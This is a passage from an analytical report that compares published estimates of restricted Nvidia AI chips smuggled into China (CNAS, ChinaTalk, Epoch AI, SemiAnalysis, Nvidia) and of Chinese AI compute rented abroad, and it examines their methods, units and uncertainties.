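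Power doesn't reveal ownership or origin either. The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company using them can be three different firms. According to Chinese financing filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. In the Aperia case, the link to Shanghai also came from documents submitted to Chinese authorities and from serial numbers, according to Business Today. The 176 chips involved would need only about 0.26 MW, less than many office buildings.

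China's total data center capacity doesn't help much in detecting diverted chips. The illustrative smuggled stock needs 0.74 GW of IT power, about 15% of the 5 GW of AI data centers that UBS's Ken Liu says China built in two years. Around Horinger, 24% of the racks were empty. If that is typical, Chinese data centers have more unused space than the smuggled chips would fill, and occupancy alone could explain a surplus or shortage of capacity.

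### The desert sites

In the best-known attempt to find restricted chips through data centers, Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China's western deserts. Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Secondhand accounts differ on the number of sites. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* lists about 30, while 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* lists 39, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and says a single state-owned complex in Xinjiang's Yiwu County would hold 70% of the chips.

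All the chips were H100s or H200s, so the plans are easy to convert:

- Whole plan: 115,000 × 1.45 kW = 167 MW of IT power.
- Yiwu complex: 80,500 × 1.45 kW = 117 MW.
- The other 38 sites: 34,500 chips, or about 900 chips and 1.3 MW each.

Only the Yiwu complex would be large by the standards of satellite analysts.

Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way outside Yiwu. It found no evidence that China had collected, or could collect, 115,000 banned chips, according to a quotation from the article on the link blog skybrian-links. The US officials it spoke to had not known about the building program and doubted that any smuggling network could get more than 100,000 chips to one place. The project documents don't specify where the chips would come from, according to The Decoder.

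There is still no public confirmation that the sites were finished or that the chips arrived. By October 2026, US officials had changed their view of the quantity and believed that China had already smuggled in at least 115,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's sources as reported by Engadget. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000. The planned number therefore looks attainable for China as a whole, but that is not evidence that the chips reached Yiwu. The owners could also have switched to Ascend 910Cs, in which case 167 MW would provide about 80,000 H100e and the buildings would look much the same from above.

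A data center's location is weak evidence that its chips were diverted. Since 2021 the Chinese government has encouraged companies to put data centers in the less populated west, where land and power are cheaper. Taipei Times (2026) describes dozens of data centers in the southwestern province of Guizhou, including a Huawei complex. A new data center in a remote part of Xinjiang fits this policy whether its chips are legal or diverted.

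### Sites that no database lists

Small sites are the easiest to miss. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power, and the Federation of American Scientists' method is meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller operators can use existing buildings in cities, where a few rooftop cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. Small sites also get less news coverage. The whole illustrative stock of smuggled chips could fit in eight sites just under 100 MW each, or in about 570 sites of 1.3 MW, the size of the smaller desert projects.

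Epoch AI measures the coverage of its data center database by dividing the computing power at the listed sites by the total from its chip sales records. On December 3, 2026, the result was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. When the database opened in November 2025, it had 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

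The 46% is a share of worldwide computing power, not of buildings. Most of the listed sites are American, so the share for China is probably lower, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. The other 54% is unlisted for ordinary reasons. It includes small sites, most sites that opened before 2024, and large sites that Epoch AI hasn't yet studied.

The interval is wide because both totals in the division are estimates. It also means that smuggled chips can't be found by subtracting the chips located from the chips sold. The world had roughly 15 million H100e in late 2025. Even if the database had covered 79% of that, it would have missed more than 3 million H100e, nearly five times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

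## How far do the published totals agree, and what drives their uncertainty?

Neither power supply nor satellite images can show how many restricted chips reached China, so readers mostly judge a published total by comparing it with the others. Three groups have modeled smuggling specifically: CNAS for 2024, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI for 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis, Nvidia and US officials have since given figures in other units, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

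### The totals by year

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
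| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

(The ranges are 90% intervals. All the figures come from a comparison by Epoch AI except the 140,000, which is ChinaTalk's own.)

In each year Epoch AI's median in H100e is about 54% above the other group's. Epoch AI puts this down mainly to chip mix, but its own figures suggest that chip mix explains half of the difference at most:

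- **2024.** Epoch AI counts 24% more chips than CNAS, and its average chip is 24% more powerful. It assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67% and filled the rest with A100s.
- **2025.** Epoch AI counts 30% more chips than ChinaTalk, and its average chip is 19% more powerful. ChinaTalk's figures work out at 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies that about 30% were Blackwells. Epoch AI's 1.71 implies nearly half.

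Epoch AI's 2025 chip mix is better supported, because the Financial Times found that B200s were the most widely available chip and the Supermicro indictment mentions them. With that mix, ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips would equal about 370,000 H100e.

### How ChinaTalk reached 452,000

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its 2024 number from CNAS and simulates 2025 with 200,000 Monte Carlo draws. The inputs are meant to account for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and reported cases such as the $1 billion one in the Financial Times.

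ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers have an incentive to bring in the best chips. Using CNAS's own mix of chips gives 103,000 H100e instead, which would lower ChinaTalk's two-year total to about 415,000.

The 452,000 is the sum of two medians, 140,000 and 312,000, and its interval was found by adding the two lower ends and, separately, the two upper ends. This method is exact only if the errors in the two years always move together, so that a low value for 2024 comes with a low value for 2025. If the errors are independent, the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians, because each year's distribution is skewed upward, and the interval is narrower. A hand calculation with independent lognormal distributions gives a median of about 480,000 H100e and an interval of roughly 250,000 to 1.2 million.

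The CNAS and ChinaTalk medians add up to 352,000 chips, but Epoch AI's combined median for the two is 378,000. Epoch AI's own two-year estimate is 466,000 chips, with an interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million.

### Why the agreement is weak confirmation

Epoch AI points out that its median lies well within the other groups' intervals and that their medians lie within its interval. This is weak evidence of agreement, because any total between 294,000 and 1.3 million H100e would lie inside both ChinaTalk's interval and Epoch AI's.

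The estimates also share inputs. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 number from CNAS, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model starts from CNAS's vendor inputs. If Grunewald and Fist counted twice as many working vendors as existed, that error carries into all three totals. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for feedback on its report. The feedback probably improved the report, but it makes the totals less independent.

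None of the totals includes chips smuggled between October 2022 and the end of 2023. Epoch AI cites a late 2023 analysis in which CNAS judged the volume at the time to be relatively low, so the omission is probably small.

The most informative comparison is between two estimates in Epoch AI's own report, 530,000 H100e from its diversion model and 700,000 from its resale model. The two rest on mostly separate evidence. They share a few press cases, but these make up only about 3% of the H100e on the diversion list. The medians differ by a factor of 1.3, while a typical gap would be a factor of about two if the models' errors were unrelated and as large as their intervals imply. The closeness is mildly reassuring, though it could easily be luck.

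### What Epoch AI gains by averaging

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one random total from the diversion model and one from the resale model, then taking a weighted average of each pair, with more weight on diversion. Treating both models as lognormal and giving diversion 60% of the weight reproduces the published result almost exactly, so the actual weights are probably close to that.

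Averaging narrows the interval, because the average is very high only when both draws are high. If the diversion draw is 1.5 million and the resale draw is 500,000, the average is 1.1 million, with 60% of the weight on diversion and 40% on resale. The narrower interval is reasonable when the two methods make unrelated errors, since the errors then partly cancel.

Some of the errors are probably related, however. The Financial Times' investigation may cover some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. Any overlap doesn't count chips twice, because Epoch AI averages the two totals instead of adding them. But if Epoch AI has the price or chip mix of those servers wrong, both models will be off in the same direction, and averaging won't cancel the error.

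It is also possible that one of the models is simply wrong, for example because few of the advertised vendors have any chips. A mixture handles this better. In each run, the computer picks one model, here the diversion model 60% of the time, and uses its draw unchanged. The next table compares the rules using the same two distributions.

| Rule for combining the two models | Median H100e | 90% interval |
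|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published result | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Average of draws, unrelated errors | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million |
| Average of draws, fully shared errors | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.8 million |
| Mixture of the two models | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

The top of Epoch AI's interval is between five and six times the bottom, and the top of the mixture's interval is about ten times the bottom. The choice between averaging the draws and using a mixture also accounts for about 60,000 H100e of the published median. Epoch AI notes in its report that averaging skewed draws pulls the median up.

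The choice of how to combine the estimates matters most at the low end. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. Averaging the estimates and treating their errors as unrelated gives about a 6% chance of a total below 300,000. The mixture gives about 16%, and the diversion model alone gives close to 20%. Because the evidence overlaps only partly, I expect the true chance to lie between 6% and 16%, which makes a total under 300,000 unlikely but not remote.

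### What does 1.5 gigawatts mean?

SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the CloudMatrix comparison, published a figure that sounds much larger on November 12, 2026. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at "more than 1.5GW". The figure comes from the firm's Accelerator Model, which tracks where AI chips are made and where they go, and it excludes chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20.

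The newsletter gives its figure in gigawatts, without a chip count or chip mix, and doesn't define what the gigawatts measure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* treats them as the chips' rated power. That gives the headline's 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or about 2.14 million if all were H200s. If the gigawatts instead cover the computing equipment or the whole building, the count is far lower.

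| 1.5 GW read as | If all H100s or H200s | If all B200s | Two H100-class chips per B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power (TDP) | 2.1 million | 1.5 million | 1.9 million chips, 2.8 million H100e |
| IT power | 1.0 million | 740,000 | 910,000 chips, 1.4 million H100e |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 740,000 | 530,000 | 650,000 chips, 970,000 H100e |

If the SemiAnalysis figure refers to chip power, it is far above Epoch AI's upper end of 1.6 million H100e. It would also require about $55 billion of hardware at Epoch AI's prices, more than 20 times the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme. If it refers to IT power or facility power, it falls within Epoch AI's interval. The SemiAnalysis figure also presumably runs into 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025.

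In *No Red Flags*, a follow-up dated December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) attribute at least $11 billion of trade in 2026 largely to AI chips. They base this on price, because the servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each and only AI servers cost that much. At those prices, $11 billion buys about 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or 200,000 to 250,000 chips.

If these were B200-class chips, they would need roughly 0.6 to 0.7 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's median stock through 2025 needs about 1.0 GW at the same peak PUE, which brings the total to 1.6 to 1.7 GW and matches "more than 1.5GW". Counting only chip power, the total is about 0.6 GW. The published figure therefore looks most likely to mean facility power, although SemiAnalysis considers the public trade data a minimum and may have found many more chips through private sources.

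The price evidence is better than a gap between two countries' trade totals because it identifies the kind of goods. Nanos and colleagues also report that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China, but they accept that origin rules and ordinary servers explain part of this gap. They don't mention that some of the re-exports they describe from the United States may be lawful. H200s sold to China under the January 2026 policy must first pass through a US laboratory, and they could cost about as much as smuggled ones.

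SemiAnalysis's broader argument is that factories ship many more chips than data centers outside China report installing. That gap is the difference between two very large numbers, so it is sensitive to small counting errors. With a world stock of around 20 million H100e, a 5% undercount of installed chips would create an apparent surplus of a million H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

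Nobody has published a Commerce Department figure that could settle the matter. SemiAnalysis claims that the department shares its assessment, but Thomas notes in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit* that the firm offered no evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no count of smuggled chips when it announced the remote-access rule in November.

### Nvidia's half of one percent

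In October 2026, after Lava found B300s in China Telecom's network, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling a nonfactor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and contrasted this with "tens of millions of GPUs in service" in approved countries.

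The percentage is easy to reproduce. The prosecutions on Epoch AI's list, including the Singapore ones, involve about 99,000 chips in total. Nvidia's "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so the share is at most about 0.5%. The next table keeps Nvidia's denominator and changes the numerator.

| Chips counted as diverted | Share of 20 million GPUs | Share of 40 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
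| Court cases: 99,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| All cases on Epoch AI's list: 157,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Epoch AI's median: 466,000 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Top of Epoch AI's interval: 1,086,000 | 5.4% | 2.7% |

Nvidia's arithmetic is correct for court cases, but the resulting share doesn't cover all smuggling, because the numerator leaves out Megaspeed, which has not faced charges, and any smuggling that investigators haven't found.

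The denominator also favors Nvidia. A count of GPUs gives an old, slow chip the same weight as a B200, whereas smugglers have concentrated on fast ones. In H100e, the court cases alone come to about 160,000. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is roughly 3% of the world stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e, so the court cases are about 0.7% of it. Epoch AI's stock also includes chips by other designers such as Google, and the smuggled chips are nearly all Nvidia's, so their share of Nvidia's own output must be higher than 3%. (The smaller world stock of 15 million H100e that Epoch AI's database implied earlier in late 2025 would make the share 4.4%.)

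Nvidia's tone has changed since October. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, calls smuggling too complex for any company to stop alone but gives no estimate of its size.

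### Two million, three million and the official numbers

The heading "Zero consequences for three million chips", in ChinaTalk's November episode on the new rule, probably refers to chips that McGuire alleged in the same episode Chinese firms had made at TSMC. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists TSMC's part in producing over three million such chips among the failures of the controls. No smuggling total includes these chips, and three million smuggled Nvidia chips would be nearly three times the top of Epoch AI's interval.

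The unit may be misleading here too. If the three million are dies, they would make at most 1.5 million finished chips such as the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies.

Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's April report gives a median of 466,000 chips and an upper end of 1.09 million, so the two million figure doesn't come from that report. I would not use it until someone identifies its source.

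US officials believed that at least 115,000 chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's sources in October. That minimum is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. It is close to the 99,000 chips in the court cases, and much of it may come from those cases. Michael Kratsios's allegation about Moonshot concerned particular servers, not a national total.

### Which inputs matter most?

Moving each input from one end of its range to the other, while holding the rest at their middle values, shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty. The next table gives the results of doing this by hand for Epoch AI's model, with a 60/40 weighting of the two estimates and a 28% detection rate as middle values. The starting total is about 610,000 H100e, lower than the published median because the calculation averages two medians instead of random draws.

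| Input | Range | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% down to 10% | 400,000 to 1.2 million |
| Number of vendors in 2025 | 20 to 200 | 470,000 to 1.05 million |
| Sales per vendor, market-wide | 0.44 to 2.3 times the middle | 450,000 to 970,000 |
| Arrival in China, Supermicro and Megaspeed | lowest to highest share | 450,000 to 760,000 |
| Chip mix in 2025 | 30% to 70% Blackwell | 540,000 to 690,000 |
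| H100e per B200 | 2.3 or 2.5 | 580,000 to 610,000 |

(The Blackwell range is illustrative. The sales range is the 90% interval of the random factor that Epoch AI applies to all vendors in 2025, used here for both years.)

The detection rate ranks first among the sources of uncertainty, partly because Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight. Sales per vendor rank first in CNAS's model, which has no detection rate. They rank lower here only because Epoch AI lets large and small vendors partly offset each other, so anyone who thinks all vendors do well or badly together would rank sales per vendor first.

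For the chips that allegedly went through known companies, the main uncertainty is whether they arrived. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The blocked inspections make an innocent explanation harder to believe, but they don't make the count any more certain. The Justice Department is investigating, and charges that specified quantities would remove much of this uncertainty.

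Chip mix matters less than one might expect from the gap between the published totals, and even less when the estimate starts from dollars, because B200s cost more. The conversion factor for one chip matters little if all the estimates use H100e. With gigawatts, as in the SemiAnalysis claim, the choice of unit changes the total by a factor of almost three, making it about as important as the detection rate.

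### How much one indictment moved ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling after the Supermicro indictment in March 2026. This single case increased its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk used the indictment to correct the bottom of a range, adding 72,000 H100e, about half of the whole alleged scheme at Epoch AI's prices. Epoch AI treated the same case as a sample of a larger trade, so at a detection rate of 25% it counts for about 340,000 H100e.

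Estimates should change with new evidence, but the size of this jump suggests that ChinaTalk's interval for 2025, 176,000 to 565,000 H100e, is too narrow. One indictment shifted the median by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and several investigations of similar size are still open. ChinaTalk warns that each new data point can change the estimate wildly.

Tom's Hardware mentions a report alleging that a former Megaspeed executive facilitated the smuggling of $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, around 240,000 GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. That would exceed ChinaTalk's median estimate of 216,000 chips for all of 2025. But $7.5 billion is also the reported minimum for everything Megaspeed bought, including chips it apparently rented out, so adding all 240,000 to a smuggling total would count every purchase as a diverted chip.

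## What share of China's AI compute is smuggled, and what share is rented abroad?

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. To calculate that share, an analyst needs a total for China, and the total depends on whether it includes rented compute:

smuggled share = smuggled ÷ (smuggled + legal imports + Chinese-designed chips + rented compute)

Smuggled chips are also part of the total, so an error in counting them changes their share by a smaller proportion. If their estimated share is a sixth but their true number is twice the estimate, the true share is 29%, not a third.

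### Counting the supply

ChinaTalk published the most detailed public total in April 2026, adding up the four sources separately.

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented compute | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
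| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate. The figures come from Epoch AI's sales data, which for Nvidia and AMD start from revenue in company earnings reports. H20s make up almost half of the H100e and H800s a quarter. Nvidia designed both chips for China, so analysts can attribute the sales to Chinese buyers. The number of A100s that China bought before October 2022 is less certain, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide.

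Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-designed chips. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of large sales abroad. For the smaller designers, ChinaTalk used company reports, some of which stop in mid-2025. Much of Huawei's production has used stockpiled silicon from TSMC. Counting every Huawei chip as a product of evasion would raise the evaded share from 16% to 41%. The 41% figure is an upper limit because Chinese factories made some of the silicon.

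The smuggled figure comes from the simulation that the previous section examined, and the rented figure from a similar one.

ChinaTalk got the interval for the total by adding the low ends together and the high ends together, as it did for smuggling. If the four errors are unrelated, a hand calculation gives roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million H100e. The true interval could be narrower still, because a company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to buy smuggled ones. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is correct to within an order of magnitude.

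### From a third to a sixth

Epoch AI's estimate that "roughly a third" is smuggled covers only chips inside China. In its report, the nearly 300,000 H100e in alleged cases equal a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production combined, so those two sources total 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 1.8 million, 36% of it smuggled.

ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China give a smuggled share of 25% rather than a third, because it counts fewer smuggled chips and more of the others. Including rented compute lowers the share to 16%. Different chip counts therefore explain a little over half of the gap between a third and a sixth, and including rented compute explains the rest.

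The next table separates the two effects by combining several smuggling estimates with ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources.

| Smuggled H100e | Share of chips inside China | Share with rented compute included |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end: 290,000 | 18% | 11% |
| ChinaTalk, median: 452,000 | 25% | 16% |
| Epoch AI, median: 660,000 | 33% | 22% |
| Epoch AI, high end: 1.6 million | 54% | 40% |

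Epoch AI notes that at the top of its interval, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. That is true of chips inside China, but not once rented compute is included. Combining figures from two organizations could also count some chips twice, because Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted up to 50,000 chips, and a count of rented compute may include some of the same chips.

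The share of chips inside China matters for estimating how much compute Chinese companies would keep if the United States cut off renting. Estimates of what they can use today need to include rented compute.

Neither share accounts for the quality of the chips. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, two countries each have 2 million H100e, but only the one with 300,000 of the best chips can train the next generation of leading models. The other has 50,000 of the best chips and many weaker ones. In ChinaTalk's April count, the only legal Nvidia chips in China with the H100's arithmetic speed are H800s, which total about 116,000 H100e. If all the smuggled chips are at least as fast as an H100, as ChinaTalk assumes, they supply about 80% of the computing power from Nvidia chips of that class in China.

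### Does the demand-side estimate confirm the total?

A day after the supply count, ChinaTalk published a companion estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked out how many chips China's AI use requires. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had reached about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. Serving users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. This covers chatbots, business software, product recommendations, video generation and surveillance.
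2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e for this work.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, it provides 2,336 hours, so training needs 298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e.
4. Together that is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

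The last step divides the earlier result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. That 20% comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges, not from measurements. Corvino's range runs from 10%, which gives 5.6 million H100e, to 30%, which gives 1.9 million, so almost any plausible supply count would have appeared to agree with the estimate.

There is also a problem with how the steps fit together. The 558,000 H100e already includes idle time, because Corvino divided by 55% for serving and allowed for eight idle months a year in training. Dividing by the share of chips in use then counts the same idle time again. The number of chips actually running at an average moment is much lower:

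- Serving users: 237,000 H100e.
- Training: 298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = 34,000 H100e.
- Total running: 271,000 H100e.

Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of the published figure. Reaching 2.8 million requires assuming either that only about 10% of the chips are running or that four out of five are out of service altogether. Some chips are always in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation, but four out of five is hard to believe.

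Official data on AI use suggest that ChinaTalk's supply estimate is too low. Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, reports a government survey that counted about 21,100 trillion tokens processed in China in 2025. Corvino converted American business use into chips at roughly 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, China's 2025 total would need 3 million H100e running nonstop, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the whole supply. A commenter on the ChinaTalk article made the same objection with a later official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day, which would need 7.3 million H100e at the same rate.

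The conversion rate is probably too low for most of these tokens. In the SemiAnalysis tests of GB300 racks, throughput equaled about 2.8 million or 13.3 million tokens per H100e-hour, depending on the software. At those rates, 140 trillion tokens a day would need 2.1 million or 440,000 H100e. Even 440,000 is nearly twice Corvino's figure for serving users. His estimate of the workload may be too low and his allowance for idle chips too high, and the two errors could offset each other. The match with the supply count is therefore weak evidence that 2.8 million H100e is right.

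### The official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own total. A reader of ChinaTalk's supply article pointed to a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. The agency repeated the figure in its Digital China Development Report, published on June 8, 2026. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the figure without specifying the number format, while Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) specifies 16-bit arithmetic (FP16).

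An H100 manages 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so:

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 1.61 million H100e

Mistaking the figure for 8-bit operations would give 800,000 H100e. Some local officials may have mixed the formats. Tom's Hardware describes a data center in Xinjiang with an official capacity of 24,000 petaflops, said to equal about 12,000 H100s. That is 2 petaflops per chip, the H100's 8-bit speed. If the national total includes many figures like this one, the real number of H100e is between 800,000 and 1.6 million.

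Taken at face value, the official total is 11% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.82 million H100e for all chips inside China and 18% above the 1.36 million that remains without smuggled chips. It therefore supports the rough size of the denominator but doesn't show whether the agency counted smuggled chips. The difference of about 240,000 H100e between the official total and the 1.36 million isn't a reliable estimate of smuggling, because a 10% error in the figure for legal and Chinese-designed chips would change it by more than half.

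The growth of the official figures also raises doubts about what they cover. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports 2,592 exaflops for the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, which implies about 1,050 a year earlier. On these numbers, China added about 270 exaflops in the third quarter of 2025 and 540 in the fourth.

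The fourth-quarter increase equals about 540,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2025. Part of the increase may come from a wider count or from installing chips delivered earlier. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, 14% below the official number.

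### How analysts estimate rented compute

Rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's April total and the least certain in absolute terms. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the supply count, began with data centers abroad that Chinese companies had built or reserved. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Zakaria gave each project a range of chip counts and added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tenders and press reports. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. The multiplier is the inverse of an assumed detection rate, so multiplying by two assumes that half of all renting is public.

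A few deals have published chip counts. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, they come to the following:

| Deal | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance through Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Alibaba through Megaspeed, Malaysia | 17,900 | 45,000 |
| Tencent through a cloud provider, Japan | 15,000 | 38,000 |
| Total | 68,900 | 173,000 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports the $1.2 billion Tencent deal. The three deals together make up 17% of the 1.03 million, so most of the estimate depends on the Johor cluster, the less documented projects and the multiplier.

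Announced deals can also be much larger than the capacity in operation. When the press reported ByteDance's $2.5 billion project, Aolani was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or about 4% of the plan, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets wider bounds. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of reported rentals. For the upper bound, King started from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025 and subtracted chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, chips reserved for leading American AI developers, and others not for rent. That left about 9 million. The upper bound is unlikely because Chinese customers would have to be renting nearly everything available. King considers 670,000 more likely if the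 press reports are accurate.

With ChinaTalk's 1.82 million H100e inside China, these numbers give very different rented shares:

- King's lower bound, 670,000: 27%.
- ChinaTalk's median, 1.03 million: 36%.
- ChinaTalk's upper end, 1.8 million: 50%.
- King's upper bound, 9 million: 83%.

The range is so wide mainly because cloud providers and data center developers rarely disclose their customers. The French bank Natixis sorted data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia by known owners and tenants, and linked 32% of operating capacity to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. These percentages cover all data center capacity, not only AI chips, but they suggest that unknown tenants could at most double the known Chinese share in these countries.

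The Institute for Progress (IFP) published another estimate in October 2026, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports as about 1 million rented H100e out of 4.6 million for 2026, or 22%. The Business Times reports 23%, with about two-thirds of the renting in Southeast Asia, while iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports 24%, with three-quarters in that region. A count limited to Southeast Asian sites would therefore miss a quarter to a third of the rented compute.

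### Why the rented share fell to a fifth

In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China rented about a fifth of its AI compute abroad, down from 36% in April. The share fell because ChinaTalk's new model has far more computing power inside China, about 4.8 million H100e compared with 1.8 million in April, and not because renting shrank. ChinaTalk puts rented clusters at about 1.2 million H100e, and it compared the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for with China's "entire rented pool". If 1.2 million is a fifth, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure.

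Some of that growth is real. Chinese-designed chip supply could reach 3.5 million units in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Chinese companies have bought over a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. But the other totals for chips inside China are lower. If the official September figure of 2,592 exaflops is measured at 16-bit precision, it equals 2.6 million H100e, and 1.2 million rented H100e would still be almost a third of the combined total. So whether the rented share fell at all depends on which count of chips inside China is right.

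ChinaTalk's two estimates also don't fit together well. By its count of Epoch AI's data, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the rented pool was 1.2 million in November, it was only around 500,000 at the start of the year, about half of the April estimate. The April figure was probably too high, perhaps because it included clusters still under construction. If it was right, the pool should now be closer to 1.7 million H100e, and the share about 26%.

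Three Johor campuses hold 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. A mistake about that tenant would substantially change the rented total.

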